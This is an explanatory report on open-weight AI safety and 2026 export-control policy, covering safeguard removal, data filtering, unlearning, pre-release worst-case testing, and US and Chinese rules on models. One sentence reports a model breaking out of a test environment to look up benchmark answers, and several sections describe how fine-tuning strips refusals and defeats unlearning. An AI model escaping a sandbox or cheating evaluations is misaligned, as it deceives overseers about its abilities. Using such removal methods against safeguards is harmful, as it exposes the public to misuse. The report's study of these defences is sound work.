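A model gets most of its knowledge from the first stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests near the end, with far fewer examples. This late training changes how the model responds but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described such changes as a "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities. A little more training can undo these changes, and the abilities come back quickly because the model never lost them.

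OpenAI confirmed this with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. This training cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities.

Users can also weaken refusals by accident. Many companies fine-tune a downloaded model on their own documents, and this can undo safeguards even if the documents are harmless.

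### Filtering, unlearning and tamper resistance

Developers have three main ways to make a safeguard go deeper.

With data filtering, the developer removes dangerous documents from the training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing subject, which takes more data and training than uncovering something it has already learned. But the developer has to choose the filter before the most expensive part of training, and may not find out that it failed until training ends.

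Unlearning starts with a finished model and tries to destroy a particular body of knowledge. One leading method, circuit breaking, changes the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text. Training reduces a quantity that is roughly:

loss = a × (change in activations on ordinary text) + b × (similarity between new and old activations on dangerous text)

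The first term keeps the model working normally, while the second pushes the activations for dangerous text away from their old pattern until the rest of the network can no longer use them. The numbers a and b set the balance between these two goals.

In tamper-resistance training, the developer attacks a copy of the model by fine-tuning it to bring back the dangerous ability, measures how well that worked, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. The developer repeats this many times. The method takes a lot of computing power, and it may not protect against kinds of attack that the developer did not try.

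Unlearning and tamper-resistance training have done badly in independent tests. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack these methods with hostile fine-tuning, even the best last only several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Many fail within dozens. Developers often report that their own methods withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

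### Training a model without dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, tested filtering by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design but differed in what the researchers had removed from their training text.

The researchers made a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. A program then searched the training text for these terms. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further review. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier selected which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering this way takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

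For the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, 8.4 percent of the total, because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing dangerous ones. They compared two filters in a shorter final stage that used higher-quality text. The word list alone removed 9.4 percent of those documents, and the word list combined with the classifier removed 5 percent.

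To measure the effect, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless but closely related to dangerous ones. A model could score 46 percent on the original test by always picking the longest of the four options, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model could not compare the options.

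The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology. Biologists might still notice a difference, because the word list removed many harmless biology documents.

#### How much retraining the models withstood

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

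This is not much protection in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get. The collection they used, together with its test questions, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make and covers only relatively harmless material.

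Someone with the expertise to write a dangerous collection may not need the model's help. Filtering should therefore work best against people without that expertise, whom a model could help most. This should hold at least until a skilled group publishes a retrained version.

The experiment also used small models that had not been trained as assistants and performed worse than other open models of their size. Better attacks might have succeeded in fewer than 10,000 steps.

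### Supplying the missing information

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary.

Circuit breaking made a model fail even when it was given text containing the answer, so combining it with filtering the training data protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied that text.

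O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is convincing when the person needs a single fact, but less so when they need help understanding fifty papers and how they fit together. Human experts are better than non-experts at searching for answers in their field, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. If a filtered model were bad at searching, filtering would be more useful than the open-book results suggest.

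The researchers also tried teaching the model false information about biological threats. They had another model rewrite the documents with errors and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on biological threats. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology helped the models guess the answers.

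### What researchers have found since

Casper and colleagues report that later studies have also used filtering to reduce models' knowledge of dangerous biology. The method seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering from the training data. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for behaviour such as producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from few documents, while being rude or complying with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular fact.

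OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology. This is weak evidence about thorough filtering, though, because training on half as many biology documents can still expose a model to most of the important facts.

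Nobody has published a test like O'Brien's on a model anywhere near the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and filtering may get harder with scale. If 0.1 percent of the training text is dangerous and a filter misses 1 percent of it, 5.5 million dangerous tokens would get through in a dataset of 550 billion tokens, the size used in O'Brien's experiment. With the 20 trillion tokens typical of a large model, 200 million would get through, not far below the 300 million that the researchers used in their attack. Larger models may also learn more from each example, so they might need a stricter filter.

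A filter based on a list of English terms will miss dangerous facts written in Chinese or shown in a diagram. A model might also work out a dangerous fact from many harmless ones, and researchers can't yet predict when that will happen.

### Testing the worst case before release

Developers often report how frequently the released model refuses unsafe requests, but a serious attacker would retrain the model first. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tested a version that it had retrained to be harmful.

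Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expert staff and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's methods for trial-and-error training. For biology, they trained the model to stop refusing requests and gave it practice at solving specialist problems and using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions.

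They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | gpt-oss after training for harm |
|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point above o3, and about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Below o3 and human experts, slightly above R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Below o3, about level with all three open models, above human experts |
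| Fixing problems in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below o3, clearly above the open models |
| Professional hacking challenges | Below o3, and little better than before the extra training |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

The released version scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer, so a developer that tested only that version would have learned nothing about the model's knowledge.

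#### What the result justified

Before releasing gpt-oss, the company wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers decided that the retrained model did not reach High in biology or hacking. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss.

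These results justified publication under OpenAI's own rules and supported its claim that the added risk was small. They did not show that the model was harmless or that its safeguards worked. OpenAI had easily removed the refusals. It published the model because, even without them, the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous, so the same argument would not justify publishing a more capable one.

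The study could have underestimated the danger, because Wallace and colleagues did not put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they gave the model fairly simple tools. But the comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated the already small risk that gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not retrain those models. With the same training, those models might have matched or beaten gpt-oss.

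Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Concordia AI and Z.ai now recommend one in their framework. Maier doesn't mention one in describing the Kimi K3.1 Pro announcement, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could restore the skill Moonshot removed.

Outside evaluators can't easily do this testing for the developer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government researchers examined Kimi K3 in the days between its launch and the planned release of its weights. Evaluators can measure a model as it stands through hosted access, but to retrain it for harm they need the weights or a service that allows fine-tuning. A developer would have to share the weights with them before release and give them more than a few days.

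Evaluators also lack a standard set of attacks. Most research is on fine-tuning, but merging a model with another, removing some of its parts or rounding its weights can also weaken safeguards. A defence that withstands one kind of change may fail against another, and testing every combination would be too expensive.

### Keeping part of the model back

A developer could also publish only some of a model's layers and run the rest on its own servers. Users would do part of the computing themselves, but they could not run the whole model without the developer. This partial release could serve as a trial before a full open-weight release.

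Casper and colleagues describe two unsolved problems with the idea. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers from the data that passes through them, and nobody knows how many layers a developer would have to keep to prevent this. The method is also slow, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token would require an exchange with the server.

Encryption could in theory let people hold a complete model that works only on inputs the developer has approved. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

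### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Dangerous biology depends heavily on specialised facts, and most of them appear in a small part of the scientific literature. A developer can remove that part from the training data and still have a model that writes good programs and answers most questions. Hacking depends more on general skills. To build an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out why it fails, write a program and keep going after mistakes. A developer that removed all the data that teaches those skills would no longer have a useful programming model.

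A model can also make up for missing knowledge more easily in hacking than in biology. If an exploit fails, the computer shows the result within seconds and the model can try again. Only a laboratory experiment can correct a wrong guess about a pathogen, and that may take days or weeks. Much of the information needed for a cyberattack is also in the target program itself. Moonshot's test gave the model the source code and a hint, so it was an open-book test, where filtering is weakest.

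OpenAI's experiment supports this explanation. Training gpt-oss on hacking challenges barely improved its scores, mainly because its failures had little to do with security. It managed time badly, misused its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Better general training can fix all these faults, and Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro much more of it than it gave Kimi K3. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 had already broken out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A model that is good at getting around obstacles can end up hacking without being asked to.

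Filtering could still do more against hacking than Moonshot's figures suggest. The company filtered the data late in training, and a model that had never read about exploits might be considerably worse at building them, although general programming ability might make up for most of the loss. Finding out would require training two large models from scratch, one with that material and one without, and then trying to teach the second the missing skill, which would be expensive.

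Filtering out security material also affects defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations check their own software, especially old systems that rarely get a security review. Defenders can often fix a flaw without building an exploit, so a filter that removed only material on building exploits would hurt attackers more. But Moonshot removed security material more generally, and its published comparison covers only exploits. A second comparison, on finding and fixing flaws, would show how much the filtering hurt defenders.

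## Export law applied to models: the US order of June 2026 and China's draft of October 2026

Moonshot itself decided which skills to cut from Kimi K3.1 Pro. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began to decide who may have a model, and both turned to export law, which limits what people may send out of a country. US export controls can cover goods, services, technology, information and money (Cremean, 2026). Export controls work best on physical goods such as chips, which somebody has to carry across a border. A hosted model stays on its developer's machines, and a published weight file is available in every country at once, so export law suits neither well.

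### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. "Foreign person" covers companies incorporated outside the United States and everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, wherever they are. The order therefore applied to a French bank, a Canadian working for an American company, and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

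Anthropic could not check the nationality of every user at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) relays press reports on why the government issued the order. Another US company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, giving anyone who used it the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write exploits for them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). If so, the government had singled out one company for a common fault. Some observers suspected this because the Department of War had labelled Anthropic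 a supply-chain risk in February. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Commerce let certain trusted partners, all American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). That date probably explains why the Moonshot employee who joked about copying Fable in 15 days dated Fable's release to 1 July.

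On the same day as the partial exemption, another American developer announced a similar restriction at the government's request. It was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for this kind of cooperation. The developer called the restriction a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks.

### The "is informed" letter

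Most export controls are public lists, and every exporter needs a licence to send a listed item to the countries concerned. The Commerce Department can also tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with a public rule. The letters are fast because the department doesn't have to consult anyone, but other companies can't see what it has forbidden or why.

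Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. Commerce had relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It had also relied on a regulation that lets it require a licence when an export might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

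The regulation is a poor match for what Commerce did. Mayer Brown accepts that models that are good at hacking could be useful to those services, but knows of no precedent for using this power against every foreigner in every country. The regulation doesn't easily justify requiring a licence for a Canadian accountant, for example. The 2018 law is broader, so the government's case depends mainly on whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

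### Is using a hosted model an export?

US law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, this counts as an export to the engineer's home country. The "deemed export" rule, as it is known, applies only if the company releases technology or source code, the form of a program that people can read and edit.

A user of Fable sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the network design or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has read the word "release" narrowly. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that merely being able to access a technology isn't one either. It also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if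 no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Members of Congress have proposed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that they think it doesn't have that power now.

The government's best reply is that selling a model's answers could amount to handing over the technology if customers can use them to train a copy of the model, a process called distillation. The essay in Harvard Law Review compares these answers to object code, which computers can run but people can't easily read. Companies sell programs in this form. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. If the possibility of slow and imperfect copying doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's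 answer one.

Distillation also takes far more answers than an ordinary customer collects. The argument could therefore support limiting suspicious bulk use, but it doesn't support banning everyone without US citizenship or a US residence permit.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested treating a model's answers as the controlled technology instead. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer that explained how to build one might qualify. This avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. But Commerce's letter covered the two models as a whole and didn't name any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Under this theory, answers unrelated to controlled items would need no licence, so the department would have to regulate particular answers instead of access to the models.

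On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that had been using Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce ended the order a week later, which left the court with little reason to rule. The sceptics have the stronger argument, but a future government could still send such a letter. A company that got one would probably obey first and sue afterwards, because a delay could expose it to penalties.

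### Why US export law has little hold on published weights

Lawfare reports that the day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised that companies anywhere could download it and run it on their own hardware. Commerce had just cut off two models that their developer could monitor and correct, but it could do nothing about GLM-5.2, which nobody could switch off.

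One reason is that US export rules exclude published material, so nobody needs a licence to send software or information abroad once it is freely available to the public. This makes practical sense, because a government gains little by licensing something that foreigners can already get. A developer might therefore need a licence to send a weight file to one foreign customer, but the controls no longer apply if it releases the file to everyone.

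The exclusion also protects free speech. US courts are very suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before publishing. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a licence requirement for publishing encryption code, and two courts agreed with him that source code is speech. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The government can't easily use sanctions law instead, because Congress has barred the president from using it to block "informational materials".

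Whether weights are speech is less clear. Programmers can learn ideas by reading source code, but nobody can read a list of a trillion numbers, so a court might treat a weight file more like a machine than a book. However, researchers study weights to find out how models work, and a ban on publishing them would stop that research too. A government that tried to require licenses for publishing weights could expect years of litigation.

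Even a rule that survived would bind mainly American developers. Commerce can sometimes claim authority over foreign goods made with American equipment, and many Chinese models were trained on Nvidia chips, but the exclusion for published material would probably cover those models too. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites two Chinese legal scholars who noticed this and describe Chinese open-weight models as hard for American regulators to block. By July, people in Washington were instead discussing a ban on open-weight models from certain countries, or labels showing where a model came from. These measures would limit American use of the models rather than Chinese exports.

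#### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The US government did once write a rule for model weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. It would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to most of the world. It did not cover published weights. The framework also capped chip exports by country.

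The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Commerce said the rule would have stifled American innovation. No similar rule has replaced it.

The threshold was high. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 would have fallen below it, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took only about a seventeenth as many operations as the threshold. A fixed threshold also gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls 2.8-fold a year, then two years after the rule was written a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with:

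10²⁶ ÷ 2.8² ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about an eighth of the limit. The government would have had to lower the threshold every year or measure what models can do.

Unlike the order of June 2026, the rule would still have covered the copying of closed model weights to servers abroad. Copying the weights transfers the technology itself, and whoever controls the server can then use the model without its developer. Requiring a licence for that transfer would have had a much firmer legal basis than requiring one to query a model.

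### Where controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that people can't easily avoid and that a government can reach.

Export controls are easier to enforce before a model is released, because the developer needs chips to train it and the weights are on a small number of machines until publication. Once the weights can be downloaded, anybody can copy them.

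Commerce acted at one of these points in November 2026, when it limited Chinese companies' ability to rent American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre outside China now needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides significant computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Unlike the June order, this rule applies to a physical item, so the government doesn't have to claim that logging in to a computer is an export. It regulates the sale of the chip, which is clearly within its power, and bases the licence requirement on who the buyer's customers are.

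Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that the US lead in computing power in 2027 would double from 6 times to 12 times if the United States enforced its limits on rented computing, stopped smuggling and ended sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. By the formula used earlier for a lead in chips, this would delay a follower by roughly four to eight months, though followers have usually done better than it predicts.

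Those months of delay would not change what happens when the next strong open-weight model arrives. An article in Just Security on American and Chinese technological power similarly accepts that export controls can gain time, but not that they can settle who leads in AI when developers everywhere are sharing and adapting open-weight models. Only the government of the country where a developer works can easily stop it from publishing, and for most of the strongest open-weight models that is the Chinese government.

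### What China was considering before October

Chinese leaders have supported open-weight models for practical reasons. Chinese companies have far fewer advanced chips than American ones, so they benefit when developers around the world improve Chinese models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 percent of America's computing power. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to popular models, and let banks, ministries and the military run a model offline on secret data.

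Companies have their own motives for being open. Cheung and Wang quote a product director at Z.ai who said that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, because customers there would not accept its hosted service.

Officials were nevertheless considering limits by the summer. In early July Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also suggested treating theft or leaks of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

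About ten days later, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, and in the same speech he called for stronger risk awareness and control. Many people took the first statement as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees because of the second, and thinks the government wanted both openness and control but had not decided how to balance them.

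Legal scholar Chen Bing of Nankai University had already proposed a three-tier scheme at a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May, according to Cheung and Wang.

| Kind of open-source technology | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | File a notice with the regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Pass a security assessment and comply with export controls |
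| Core technology affecting national security | Keep it private, or share it only within strict limits |

Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in computer systems. A strict reading of the part about flaws would cover nearly every good programming model.

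Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would persuade Beijing to clamp down, because the government already watches the Chinese internet closely and a large model is expensive to run in secret. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a likelier reason, but in mid-August the best Chinese models still seemed well behind American ones at hacking. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 within about two weeks, which narrowed that gap much sooner than Webster's readers might have expected.

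### The October draft

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or requires a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

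The prohibited AI technologies include systems that generate malicious code and keep changing it to evade detection. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key infrastructure. AI that helps find flaws in software would be restricted, as would some methods of designing AI chips. An analyst quoted by Global Times, a state newspaper, said exports of the country's "core" large models are prohibited and exports of "important" ones are restricted.

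The Commerce Ministry told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the test for applying the rules would be whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside the country (*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026).

| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Outside the rules |
| As a small version running on a user's own device | Outside the rules |
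| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed, but easier or automatic |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
| Through an open-source release | Licence needed, but easier or automatic |
| By copying technology that is already public | Outside the rules |

An exporter with an automatic licence still has to file, but the ministry says it can in effect export as soon as it has filed. A company that installed a restricted model for one foreign hospital would need an ordinary licence, but would get an automatic one if it released the same model openly. A rule designed only to prevent misuse would be stricter on the open release. The distinction makes more sense as industrial policy, since an open release wins users for Chinese technology, while a private installation could give a competitor a model that China has not otherwise shared.

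#### Registration before the rules are final

Since 16 October, before the catalogue was final, exporters have had to register exports of any technology on the draft list, including transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and changes that put the technology under foreign control. The duty also covers exports that were already under way on that date.

Six days later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek. The announcement therefore mattered mainly because it suggested that the new procedure would allow open releases.

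Public consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries had not announced a final catalogue by early December, so registration was still the only part in force. Chinese developers have continued to publish model weights. Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after registration began.

### What the draft would mean for the next open release

Suppose Z.ai wants to publish a successor to GLM-5.3 after the catalogue takes effect. If the model contains no listed technology, the company can upload it as before. If it contains restricted technology, Z.ai files for a licence, gets it almost at once and then uploads the model. If it contains prohibited technology, the company presumably can't publish it, because the simplified licences are for exports the government is willing to allow.

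It is hard to tell which of these cases a strong general model falls into. GLM-5.3 can find flaws, which seems to fit the restricted entry, and write working attack code, which seems to fit the prohibited one. The ministry may have meant only systems built for those purposes, in which case the next model would need some paperwork at most. But if an official decided that a general model's hacking skills made it a malicious-code generator, the same wording could stop the release of almost any leading model.

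A developer could try to keep a model outside the draft's controls by removing dangerous skills before release. Moonshot had already done some of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the cuts a week after the draft appeared, too soon to have made them in response, and gave its own safety reasons. The draft would give other companies a commercial reason to do the same, although Moonshot's results suggest such cuts remove only a small part of a model's hacking ability.

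Someone would also have to measure those skills. CNAS warned in July that, without reliable tests, officials would get some decisions wrong, and a dangerous model that passed would spread around the world. An automatic licence makes such mistakes more likely, because it leaves no time to test a model before the developer can export it. The ministry could ask for a safety evaluation when the developer files, including a test in which the developer retrains the model to be harmful, but it has not announced such a requirement.

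Because the draft exempts technology that is already public, the government could stop a model only before its release. That is a sensible time to check it, since nobody can reverse a release. The draft allows for a check at that point but would let most open releases go ahead.

### Restricting use and restricting transfer

| | US order, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Private letter to one company | Public list, open to comment |
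| What needed permission | Any use by a foreign person | Moving listed technology out of China |
| Hosted access | Covered | Exempt |
| New open-weight releases | Not covered | Covered, usually with an automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Outside US export law | Exempt |
| In force | 12 to 30 June | Registration since 16 October, with the catalogue still a draft |

#### What each does for safety

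Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were hosted models, Anthropic could obey the June order at once, which no developer of an open-weight model could have done. If the fault was as serious as officials feared, a temporary shutdown was a reasonable precaution.

However, nationality was a bad basis for deciding whom to cut off. An American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the American would have kept access, while foreign hospitals and software maintainers would have lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Because it could not, American defenders lost access too, for two weeks in the case of the few who regained Mythos 5 and 18 days for everyone else. A requirement to fix the fault, or to check the identity of people asking for help with exploits, would have addressed the danger better.

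The order may also have pushed customers towards models with weaker safeguards. A company that loses a hosted model overnight has good reason to keep an open-weight one on its own servers, where neither the developer nor a government can correct it. Eighteen days is probably too short for many companies to have switched, but fear of another order could still lead some to do so.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a temporary control stating which capabilities concern it. Every developer would then know the threshold and could test for it before launch. According to the Just Security article on the directive, private letters may be the government's only option unless it accepts broader AI safety rules.

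China's draft comes closer to addressing the problem of open weights because it applies before release and specifically names malicious code. The Commerce Ministry justified this partly by the danger that such tools could reach non-state groups, which is also the main worry about open-weight models elsewhere. But export law is an odd way to address that danger, because it doesn't cover a criminal who uses the model inside China, and the draft exempts hosted access even to restricted models. That exemption is defensible for a service that screens requests and bans abusers, but the draft doesn't require a company to do either to qualify.

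The draft also omits biological risks from AI. Its biomedical entries would forbid the export of methods for making pathogens more harmful, but the AI entries described so far concern hacking, government systems, chips and data processing. It is unclear whether either set of entries would cover a model that could explain such a method.

#### What each does for national advantage

The United States leads in closed models, so the June order could in theory have kept a useful weapon from foreign intelligence services. They would have lost very little in 18 days, since they still had their own hackers and access to other American models. American companies lost more, because foreign customers learned from the order that Washington could cut them off without notice. Chinese scholars cite this risk when they argue against relying on foreign closed models. Supporters of chip sales similarly argue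 that China will depend on American hardware only if it can keep buying it.

The Chinese draft protects sales by letting DeepSeek and Alibaba keep charging foreigners for hosted access, while giving the government more say over who receives the technology behind it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) interprets the distinction similarly. Some entries, such as chip design, have an obvious industrial purpose. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted by Global Times, said the catalogue would stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. The ministry also promises extra help with exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in July with 28 other countries, so access to Chinese technology could become a reward for joining.

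The larger advantage to China may be the threat of cutting off supply. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing is making clear it can close off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. A start-up in Nairobi that built its product on Alibaba's Qwen would keep its copy whatever the final catalogue contains, but if China restricted exports, it would miss the next version. New models arrive every few months, so its product would soon look old. China could use that dependence in a trade dispute even if no model had become too dangerous to publish.

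Blocking even one release would give foreign developers a reason to switch to models from other countries, since they chose Chinese models partly because nobody could take them away. American companies such as Amazon also publish weights, and US export law would do little to stop them from gaining those users.

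## The 2026 dispute over open weights and concentrated power

In July 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, some US officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations responded with an open letter defending open weights, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Three days later, Dario Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that he also opposed a ban, and explained why his company had not signed. The two sides disagree about how to weigh the danger of a few companies controlling AI against the danger of a harmful model that nobody can take back.

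### Who signed and what each side wants

The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI or Google. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI and Google both signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By August, Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed about 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but still not Anthropic.

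| | The industry letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, no premature limits on open models | Tighter chip controls on China, action against large-scale distillation, compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models |
| Concessions | Developers lose control of released weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse | Open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses |
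| Claims it rejects | Closed models are safer by default | Open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or help defenders more than attackers |

The letter never mentions China or biological weapons. It compares open weights to open-source software, which runs most of the internet. Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build the strongest models and use them for permanent military superiority or repression. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether models are published, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. His second worry is misuse by criminals and terrorists. He argues that a ban on use by American companies would not prevent that either, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

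Each side's position suits its business. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Amodei's first request would keep it out of a large market. Microsoft rents out computers that run such models, while Meta and Mistral publish their own. Amazon can profit either way. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) points out that the company signed the letter and sells access to open models, but is also Anthropic's largest investor.

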